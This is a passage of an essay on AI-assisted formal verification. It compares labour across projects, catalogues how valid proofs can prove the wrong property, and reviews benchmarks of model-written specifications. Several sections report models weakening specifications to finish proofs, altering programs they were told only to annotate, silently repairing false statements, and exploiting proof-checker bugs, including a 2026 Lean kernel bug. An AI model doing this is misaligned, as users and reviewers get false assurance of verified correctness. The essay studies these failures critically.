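The result is 27 proofs about individual functions. They show that each function makes no invalid memory accesses and agrees with its model, provided that its precondition and the team's assumptions about other functions hold. The largest proof has 183,268 lines, for a function of 338 lines, and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The project documents well who did what, but Shlyakhtun and colleagues could not report how much time people spent on reviews, and they warn that their figures do not measure labour savings.

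### Labour per line of code

seL4's 20 person-years come to about 4,400 person-days, at 220 working days a year. Divided by 8,700 lines of C, that is about half a person-day per line. Two people working on xv6 for 102 days would make 204 person-days, or about 0.03 per line, which is roughly 16 times less.

A third project shows how little this ratio means on its own. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a four-week project in which one researcher directed agents that wrote and verified a small JavaScript engine, which translates programs into machine code while they run.

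| Project | Labour | Lines of code | Person-days per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 20 person-years | 8,700 | 0.51 |
| xv6 | 2 people for 102 days | 6,657 | 0.03 |
| SafeJIT | 1 person for 4 weeks | about 6,500 | 0.004 |

By this measure, Ebner was seven times as productive as Kaashoek and Zeldovich. Both projects relied on AI agents and took place in the same year, so the ratio evidently depends on a lot besides AI.

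The projects proved different properties. Ebner proved that the engine never crashes, but not that it computes the right answers. The xv6 proof is for an existing kernel that nobody had designed for verification. It covers more of the machine than the seL4 proof did, including the assembly and boot code, which the seL4 team assumed to be correct, and it also deals with eight processor cores, interrupts and power failures. The ratio does not account for this extra coverage.

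Nobody knows how many hours the two xv6 researchers worked. The 102 days are elapsed time, so they can't be compared directly with the seL4 figure, which is an estimate of effort. Typing the 160,091 words of prompts at 40 words a minute would take about 67 hours. If both researchers had worked eight hours on each of the 102 days, the total would be 1,632 hours. The actual total is probably between the two and depends mostly on how long they spent reading and thinking, which the transcripts don't record.

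Shared frameworks also distort the comparison. The seL4 team expected to need only 6 person-years for a second kernel, since its tools were already built. That would be 0.15 person-days per line, five times the xv6 figure instead of 16 times. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a new framework during their 102 days, but they based it on Rocq, the Iris library and the official RISC-V model, which others had developed. Ebner then reused parts of the xv6 setup.

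Finally, the two researchers in charge were unusually well qualified. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both had worked on several verified file systems. Their plan for the xv6 file system follows Perennial, a framework for verifying storage systems that they had helped create. Someone with less experience using the same agents might not have known which abstractions to ask for. The comparison also leaves out any projects that people started with agents and abandoned, since those seldom lead to a paper.

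Even so, the saving is probably real. If the two researchers worked all 102 days and seL4's lower estimate for a second kernel is right, expert labour per line still fell by a factor of about five, though the data don't support a more precise figure.

### Replaced, or more productive?

Agents have replaced experts at writing proofs in these projects, producing nearly all of them. According to the records, a few experts accomplished much more than before in the rest of the job. Wesselink and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their 37 algorithms, and expect people to shift towards supervising, reviewing specifications and giving strategic guidance.

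The CompCert port is the best evidence that agents could replace experts more fully, because its expert supplied almost no technical ideas. But the expert was present throughout, and someone without that background might not have planned an audit before the proof work or understood what the audit found. None of these projects included a comparison without an expert, so none can show whether the expert was necessary.

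The trials with less experienced people are small. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny completed exercises with and without an AI tool. With the tool, they succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks, or 18 of 21. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) also compared master's students' work on Dafny exercises with and without ChatGPT. The exercises in the first study included finding the smallest element of an array and reversing an array. Such tasks require almost no modelling and few abstractions, so they can't show who could direct a project like xv6.

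A more informative trial would have experienced programmers and verification engineers use the same agents to verify an existing component that has no formal specification. A third group of programmers could consult an expert for a few hours. The organisers would record everyone's working hours as well as their prompts. They would prepare versions of the component with known bugs and check whether each team's final theorem ruled those bugs out.

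If the programmers did as well as the engineers, that would be good evidence that agents can replace the experts on components of that kind. If the programmers completed their proofs but their theorems allowed the planted bugs, the scarce skill would be writing specifications. If they got stuck while their agents added lemma after lemma, they would mainly lack the ability to design abstractions. The third group would show how many projects one expert could support, which matters a lot if only a few hundred people can do this work.

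## How can a valid proof establish the wrong property?

A proof checker can't tell whether a theorem is the one the user needed, or whether its definitions describe the real program. There are six main ways for a program to pass and still be wrong, and a sorting routine can illustrate all of them:

| What goes wrong | Example with a sorting routine |
|---|---|
| The postcondition is too weak | It requires only an ordered list, and the program returns an empty one |
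| The assumptions can never hold | The precondition requires a list with fewer than zero elements |
| A requirement is missing | Nothing limits the running time, and the program takes years |
| The formal model differs from the code | The model has unlimited whole numbers, but the real program compares 32-bit numbers by subtracting them, and the subtraction overflows |
| The environment breaks an assumption | The proof assumes that nothing else changes the list, but another thread does |
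| The checker is faulty | The checker accepts a proof that contains a false step |

The faulty checker is a slightly different case, because there the proof only appears to be valid.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Dafny accepts this program:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no element of the result is larger than a later one. An empty list has no elements, so it always satisfies this requirement.

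The obvious fix is to require the result to be as long as the input, but a program can then return a list of zeros of that length. If every element of the result must also occur in the input, the program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Also requiring every element of the input to occur in the result rules out 3, 3, 3 but still allows 1, 1, 3.

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with the same elements occurring the same number of times. Dafny can express this with multisets, which record how often each element occurs but not in what order:

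```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

For the input 3, 1, 3, the multiset contains one 1 and two 3s, and the only ordered list with those contents is 1, 3, 3. The two postconditions therefore allow exactly one result for every input, and none of the useless programs meets both.

They still leave out several things that users care about, including running time. Dafny proves that the program ends, but not how long it takes. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one would meet the specification, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. Trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

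Another is stability, which means that elements that compare as equal keep their original order. Stability doesn't matter for whole numbers, because two 3s are indistinguishable. But suppose someone adapts the specification to sort people by age, and the input is Ann (30), Bob (25) and Cem (30). Both "Bob, Ann, Cem" and "Bob, Cem, Ann" would satisfy the specification, but a user who had already sorted the list by name would want the first.

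The specification also doesn't cover memory use. Dafny's lists have no maximum length, so a program that runs out of memory on a real computer can still have a valid proof.

### Assumptions that can never hold

If the precondition of `Sort` were `|a| < 0`, a program that returned 7, 2 for every input would verify, because no input satisfies the precondition. Dafny would report an error as soon as other verified code called the routine, since no caller could meet the precondition. But nothing calls the main theorem of a project, so this check would not catch a contradiction there. The contradiction may also be hard to notice by reading, because it can be spread over several conditions that each look reasonable.

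*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary language into formal statements. The test included a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model Kimina translated the step into Lean but declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The condition is therefore never met, so the Lean statement can be proved even though the original step is wrong.

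People make this kind of mistake too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined verified C code and found errors in the specifications, some several years old. In one case, a faulty stub, a simplified stand-in for a function the code calls, had hidden an error. The study also adapted a method for finding postconditions that no execution can reach, which a verifier accepts whatever they require.

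### Models that differ from the code

Tolmach and Klaus describe two formal models that didn't match the code, both from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write formal descriptions of existing systems. In one task, Claude had to describe how the data store etcd implements Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on the order of operations. Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's answer passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

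The other mismatch concerned ZooKeeper, a service that also relies on servers voting for a leader. The real code keeps votes in a table, where a server's new vote overwrites its old one. The formal description kept them in a set, where the old vote remains. If a server switches its vote from A to B, the table contains only the vote for B, but the set contains both. A proof about this description would therefore not establish that ZooKeeper's actual elections work correctly.

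### Bugs in systems that experts verified

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is meant to keep data consistent across several servers when messages are lost, and IronFleet and Verdi are also meant to do so when servers crash. The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the systems with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and similar faults.

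They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's shim treated the result of a single operating system call as a client's entire request, so when only part of a request had arrived, the server crashed while reading it. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

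Chapar was proved to guarantee that no client can see an effect without its cause, but one of its bugs violated this property. The proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates over UDP, which can deliver a packet twice. In the test, one client set an entry to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" in another entry. The network then delivered the "NA" update again, and a third client saw "Reply" but found "NA" where "Request" should have been.

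Verified code can also run out of memory. When one of Verdi's servers had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server crashed with a stack overflow. The function responsible came from verified code, but the proof hadn't covered its memory use.

Two bugs were in specifications. Chapar came with a small example program in which one client uploads a photo and then a post. Another client checks whether the post has arrived, and if so, an assertion should confirm that the photo is there too. The assertion mistakenly checked for the post again, so it could never fail.

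The other specification bug is disputed. If a client doesn't hear back from a server, it sends its request again, and IronFleet's code discards the duplicate. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. However, the specification didn't require the code to discard duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap, that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee, and that the application could discard duplicates itself. They then added a comment to the code to make this clear. Even if they were right, a programmer who assumed that "verified" included the usual guarantee would have been wrong.

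The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read only Dafny's summary line, so it missed the message that followed when the solver had crashed. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that crashed the solver, and the build tool then reported success for every program, including programs that asserted `false`.

Earlier tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler, showed a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which was unverified at the time. In one case, the compiled program returned false for `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the right-hand side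 is 0 or 1.

Two more came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores its offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't go below −32,768, but the model didn't include this limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected it, so the mistake could not silently produce a wrong program.

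Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its verified middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises the program. They found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examined the problems found in CompCert by then and traced none of them to the verified parts.

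AI-written proofs have had at least one comparable test. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of using Claude to fuzz lean-zip, a compression library that ten agents had built and verified in Lean. In about 106 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found that a 156-byte file could crash the part that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had proved nothing. The same kind of file caused a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

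The table shows where the bugs were, leaving out a handful of compiler crashes that Yang and colleagues don't assign to a part of CompCert:

| System | Proved part | Specification or machine model | Unverified code and runtime | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| CompCert (2011) | 0 | 2 | 6 | not tested |
| lean-zip | 0 | not tested | 2 | not tested |

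These numbers are small, and testing can miss bugs. Still, the zeros are impressive, because distributed protocols and compiler optimisations are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems, although those systems are much larger.

### The Lean kernel bug of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplying it by three and adding one, always leads to 1. Nobody had settled it in nearly a century. The disproof was invalid, even though Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted it. According to Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, it relied on no axioms.

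skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an analysis by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The kernel has to check every part of a new data type's definition. For one unusual kind of definition, the kernel built a helper type that omitted a parameter, so it never checked what that parameter contained. A wrongly formed expression there could produce a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean normally rejects such a definition before it reaches the kernel, so exploiting the bug requires a program that runs inside Lean and hands the definition to the kernel directly.

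Nanoda did check the parameter, but the slightly older version used had an unrelated bug that its developers had only just fixed. Because of that bug, it wrongly accepted an expression in the disproof. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report. According to the notes for the corrected version of Lean (2026), the bug also affected comparator, the tool the manual recommends for checking untrusted proofs. It was one of several such bugs that summer. Six days earlier, Lean had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an August release fixed more. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

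Checker bugs pose little practical risk for proofs written in good faith. According to the study of CompCert's trusted base, it is unlikely that anyone would stumble on such a bug by accident and not notice. The risk is greater when an AI system makes many attempts at a proof and keeps whatever the checker accepts. De Moura thinks AIs are very good at exploiting kernel bugs, and he commented, "This is going to keep happening." Checking with a second, independently written kernel still helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in each, but both kernels must be up to date.

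No known proof of verified software appears to have depended on this bug. The bug was also fairly easy to deal with, because once the kernel is fixed, a computer can recheck every existing proof. A wrong specification is harder to deal with because rechecking the proof doesn't reveal it.

Some false proofs look like kernel bugs but have a different cause. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition in Lean gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof relied on native evaluation, an extra assumption that `#print axioms` showed, so the kernel was not at fault.

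### When a model writes both the statement and the proof

Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of bugs in verified protocols. A verified component can violate its intended property only if the program contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it. This is unlikely if different people write the program and the specification.

If the same model writes both the program and its specification, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose a model believes that sorting a list includes removing duplicates. It writes a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, and a specification that requires each number to appear once. The program meets that specification, so the proof is valid and the verifier reports no error.

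Rewarding a model for finished proofs can also encourage it to weaken the statement, since a model that can't prove a strong postcondition can often prove a weaker one. Ma and colleagues point out that a verified program then guarantees only what the model chose to state, and cite studies that found weakened specifications in practice. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues more generally that models trained for long enough against an imperfect check will inevitably learn to exploit its flaws. According to *DafnyPro* (2026), models told to add only annotations to a program sometimes changed the program itself, for example by giving a variable a different starting value.

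A weakened statement can be hard to spot even if the right one is in the file. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found such cases in their own system for writing verified code. In their example, the specification file defines the correct result exactly, but the method's only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so the program verifies even though it just returns 0. A reviewer who read only the definition would miss the problem.

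Dafny's `expect` statement looks like a test, as in `expect Largest([2, 5, 3]) == 5;`. Dafny assumes the condition is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs. If a file has many such lines but no postconditions, Dafny may accept it after proving little more than that the program ends and never reads outside a list.

People have always been able to prove trivial properties, but they had little reason to. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that verification used to be so much work that a researcher's reputation depended on doing it well. People who heard that CompCert or seL4 was verified could assume that the property was worth proving. Other experts had also reviewed and built on these systems, and even so the systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number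 of people who can review it has not grown at that rate.

Mathematicians already face this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean in mathematics, the code for about 38 of those 290 didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

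Even when the code states the main theorem, checking the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently had its AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right.

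That is reasonable evidence against some mistakes but not others. The same post shows how to misstate Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version with a sound checker, so someone would notice the mistake. The postcondition of the first `Sort` is too weak rather than too strong, which makes it easier to prove.

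## How well do language models write specifications?

In tests from 2026, the best models wrote correct specifications for 57% to 83% of short, clearly stated problems. These figures are less certain than the scores for proofs, because someone has to decide what counts as a correct specification, and the studies do this differently.

A formal statement can look right but mean almost nothing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum there. The Lean version should state that there is one point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. If a model puts "for every point" before "there is a point", the statement becomes that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is always true because both can be the same point. Lean accepts both versions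 as well formed.

### Proofs without a specification

A model may write no specification if nobody asks for one. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method published in 2025 by Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each problem in three sets of Python exercises ten times. On HumanEval, the easiest set, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the files.

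They then checked whether each proof was about a separately written specification. A file passes if at least one of a method's postconditions names a predicate or function from the specification file. For example, a file with the postcondition `ensures IsLargest(a, m)` passes if the specification file defines `IsLargest`. The check only reads the text, so it takes less than a hundredth of a second.

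| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted files with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted files that passed the check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a file can fail this check and still contain a meaningful proof. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` completely specifies a function that doubles a number, but it fails because it names nothing from the specification file. Conversely, a predicate that is always true would pass. Opus 4.7 followed the example in the original prompt, which has only a list of `expect` lines and no postcondition, so its low scores don't show that it is bad at writing specifications.

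Of the accepted HumanEval files, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved no general statement about their results. Most of the programs were correct anyway, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs added very little to what the tests showed.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that enforces the check. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the test software, but the second set also provides more direct evidence of faulty specifications. In that set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the full set of checks from the VeriContest benchmark, which cover the precondition and postcondition too.

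### Testing the specification itself

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the most thorough test so far of model-written program specifications. It uses 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the model reads the English description and writes two Verus predicates, one defining which inputs are valid and the other defining which outputs are correct. It doesn't have to write a program or a proof.

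Their simplest example asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. A specification can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own kind of test:

| Test | Right verdict | Specification that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 as input | Accept | Requires every element to be larger than the one before |
| The list 3, 2, 3 as input | Reject | Doesn't require the list to be sorted |
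| Answer −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Accept | Requires the number to be in the list |
| Answer 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Reject | Accepts any position where the number occurs |

Verus predicates don't normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus tool that turns them into ordinary Rust functions. They took the tests from Codeforces' official collection and from its "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. Each problem has 234 tests on average, and a specification counts as correct only if it gives the right verdict on all of them.

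Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Each model had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem and could try its specification on three sample tests, all valid inputs or correct outputs.

GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the hidden tests had also contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. About 19% of its specifications therefore accepted everything they should have, but also something they should have rejected.

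The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, all with a single right answer for every input. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. Specifications may be harder because they have to describe every valid input and exclude every wrong answer, while a program needs only one way to compute the right one.

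Testing is a fairly reliable way to judge specifications. A failed test points to a concrete error, so tests should rarely reject a correct specification. They can miss errors, though, so the true scores may be somewhat lower. Review by a language model was less reliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 (26%).

### Comparison with an expert's version

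If an expert has already specified and verified a program, researchers can compare a model's specifications with the expert's. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) does this for 303 C functions. The VeriFast verifier tracks which parts of memory a function may use, which requires many annotations. For example, one function that adds an element to a linked list has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of supporting annotations.

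The researchers tried ten models and eight prompting methods on a small sample, then ran the best method and the best three models on all the functions. The models received the intended behaviour in English or as formal conditions and had to supply whatever else VeriFast needed. The researchers classified the results by hand. The preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, but VeriFast could verify only 31.4% of the functions. In 9% of cases, the model had changed what the C code did. The researchers also repaired 50 of the failures and traced 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of VeriFast, such as its syntax and memory rules, rather than to faulty logic.

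The models were told what each function should do, so the 92% mainly shows that they did not distort it, not that they could work it out themselves. The expert's version can also be weak. In the linked-list example, the conditions require only that the function receives and returns a list without loops, so a function that returned the list unchanged would meet them. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, so newer models would probably verify more of the functions.

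Comparing specifications carefully takes experts a lot of time. *KaPilot* (2026) is a system that writes specifications for Rust functions. Two of its developers, each with five years' experience in formal verification, spent more than 30 hours deciding whether each condition was stronger than, weaker than, different from or equivalent to the reference. Measuring how similar the wording is, or asking a language model, takes much less time, but *VerusEval* (2026) notes that neither can establish how two specifications are logically related.

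### Several correct translations

Textbook theorems are stated precisely, but each may have several correct translations into Lean, so grading against a single reference answer would be unfair. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 university-level statements without proving them. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and see its error messages, wrote valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% counted as faithful.

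A translation was accepted only if both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it at least 9 out of 10. To test the judges, three people reviewed a random sample of another system's translations without seeing the verdicts. The judges agreed with the majority of the reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. They were too strict more often than too lenient, since the reviewers confirmed about 96% of the acceptances but only about 80% of the rejections. Correcting for both kinds of mistake would raise the agent's score to roughly 61%.

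People can find these judgements difficult too. Under one theorem, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The theorem assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's library uses the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the agent's Lean statement is false. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 points.

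Lean's error messages helped the agent write valid statements more than they helped it write faithful ones. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 valid statements, of which 45 counted as faithful. With the error messages alone, it wrote 203 valid statements, of which 127 were faithful. The number of valid but unfaithful statements rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can change its meaning. When Lean's feedback was available, 82.9% of the statements from runs of one or two steps were faithful, compared with 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably need more steps, so the editing may explain only part of the difference.

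In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use Lean instead of opinion to judge translations. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to maths problems and had a language model alter each one to make it false. The systems under test translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, the system must have changed the step's meaning. The 3ˣ = 5 example in the previous section comes from this benchmark.

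In tests, four small models trained specifically to translate steps into Lean often turned false steps into true statements. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, did this most often on the harder problems. The general models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus did it less. This is probably because developers train the specialised models to produce statements that Lean can prove, which also rewards them for repairing mistakes.

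The errors that this method reports are almost always real. Three language models judged that 97.8% of the altered steps were false, and people who checked a sample largely agreed. But the method misses many other errors, so the results show only the minimum number. For example, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

Silent repair matters for software because a user's description may contain a mistake. If the model corrects the mistake without saying so, the user doesn't learn of it and might have chosen a different correction. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, a true statement with a faulty proof and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid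 proof with the correct factors. This is weaker evidence than a repaired statement would be, because they had also asked for code that Lean accepts.

### Descriptions of running systems

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the modelling part of a verification engineer's job. The language model reads a system's source code and describes the system in TLA+, a language that represents a system as a set of states and the steps between them. The eleven systems tested range from a simple lock in an operating system to programs that keep several servers in agreement.

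*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article published by the operating-systems research group SIGOPS, describes a test of specifications written by language models. The researchers record what the real system does and split the recording into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. They then check whether the specification allows each step and whether it has the properties that the system should have. When they reran the test in 2026, the leading models scored close to 100% on syntax, but only about 46% on agreement with the real code and 41% on the required properties. Scores for the required properties ranged from 16% to 81%, and Gemini 3.1 scored highest.

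Some descriptions allowed states that the system can never reach, as with the ZooKeeper votes in the previous section, while others excluded states that it routinely reaches. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. Claude Sonnet's description let the server process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own. A proof based on this description would not cover any behavior that follows from a later-round message.

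Recordings are good evidence about the code that ran, but they don't cover the rest. In one test, a locking action never occurred in the recording, so its description went unchecked. The method also relies on a language model to match names in the description to names in the code. To test this matching, Cheng and colleagues made ten variants of correct descriptions of two systems, with different names and levels of detail. All the variants received full marks.

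The 46% is an average for models in fairly simple setups. Specula, a specialised agent, gets full marks for both agreement with the code and the required properties. Its developers also run the benchmark, so they know well how it is scored, but the result suggests that better tools can remove much of the problem. Even full marks would show only that an agent can describe what a system does, because the benchmark supplies the properties that the system should have.

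### When the intent must be guessed

All of these tests start with a fairly clear account of what someone wanted, while users often provide much less. Contest problems state the permitted inputs and required output in detail, VeriFast's programs had verified versions, and SysMoBench has running code.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that one sentence can have several faithful translations. Suppose a user asks for "the position of the largest element" and the list is 5, 3, 5. The user might want the first position, the last one, or either. A model that could specify each reading correctly might still choose the wrong one. Skill in Lean or Verus would not help, because only the user knows which reading was meant. The natural solution is to ask, but none of these tests includes a user who could answer.

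Even textbooks leave some things unstated. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context. A model can translate such a statement literally or repair it, and a judge may reject either. The bug reports in SWE-Proof are probably closer to ordinary requests, but that benchmark scores the finished fix, not the specification alone. There seems to be no good measurement of how often models correctly guess what a user left unsaid.

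### Are specifications improving as fast as proofs?

The best score on VeriContest's proof task rose from 13.8% in single attempts to 100% within five months, with the later result using a newer model, repeated attempts and a different verifier. The closest comparison for specifications is by Zhang and colleagues, who gave three models the same prompt and one attempt at each of the 227 textbook statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this comparison, accepted 20.7% of its own translations, 83.3% of GPT-6 Astra's and 83.3% of Claude Opus 5.5's.

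Most of this gain came from writing valid Lean more often. GPT-5.2 wrote valid Lean for only 24% of the statements, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 96% for Opus 5.5. The judge accepted 87% to 88% of each model's valid translations. Taken at face value, these results show that the newer models were much better at writing Lean but no better at preserving meaning.

However, the judge's mistakes probably hide an improvement in the newer models. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejected translations by the two newer models, and only 4 had real errors. In the same kind of review, 7 of 9 rejected translations by the older GPT-5.2 had real errors.

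This is expected if the models improve and the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct translations and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are incorrect, it rejects 270 incorrect and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are incorrect, it rejects 9 incorrect and 99 correct ones, and the share falls to 8%.

If the review is right, well over 90% of the newer models' valid translations are faithful. This figure calls for caution because Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work, nobody checked the translations that the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But part of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer, because in nine cases Lean proved that two translations the judge had graded differently were equivalent.

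There is much less evidence on program specifications and system descriptions. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of four models whose description of etcd's Raft code was good enough to compare with the real system. It covered 7.7% of the code's actions without error, or 15.4% with a method that translates the code statement by statement. The 46% from 2026 is an average over all eleven systems, including the easy ones, and the scoring method has changed. On two of the hardest systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored only 25% overall. There seem to be no published results for the newest models on Verus-SpecGym.

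Models are therefore probably improving about as fast at translating clear statements as at proving them. The evidence for this comes mainly from one set of textbook theorems and provides little information about how well models handle vague requests.

### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, however good models become. Their argument uses a definition that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and continues as follows:

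1. Let n be the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
2. Let r = 1/(n + 1).
3. Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every natural number, there is no such n, so r is undefined and the last line refers to nothing. A faithful translator would have to refuse the text in that case, so it would need to know whether n exists. For polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n, no algorithm can always determine this. The proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions. The task would be impossible even with a device that could tell whether any program ever stops, and more elaborate definitions make it even harder.

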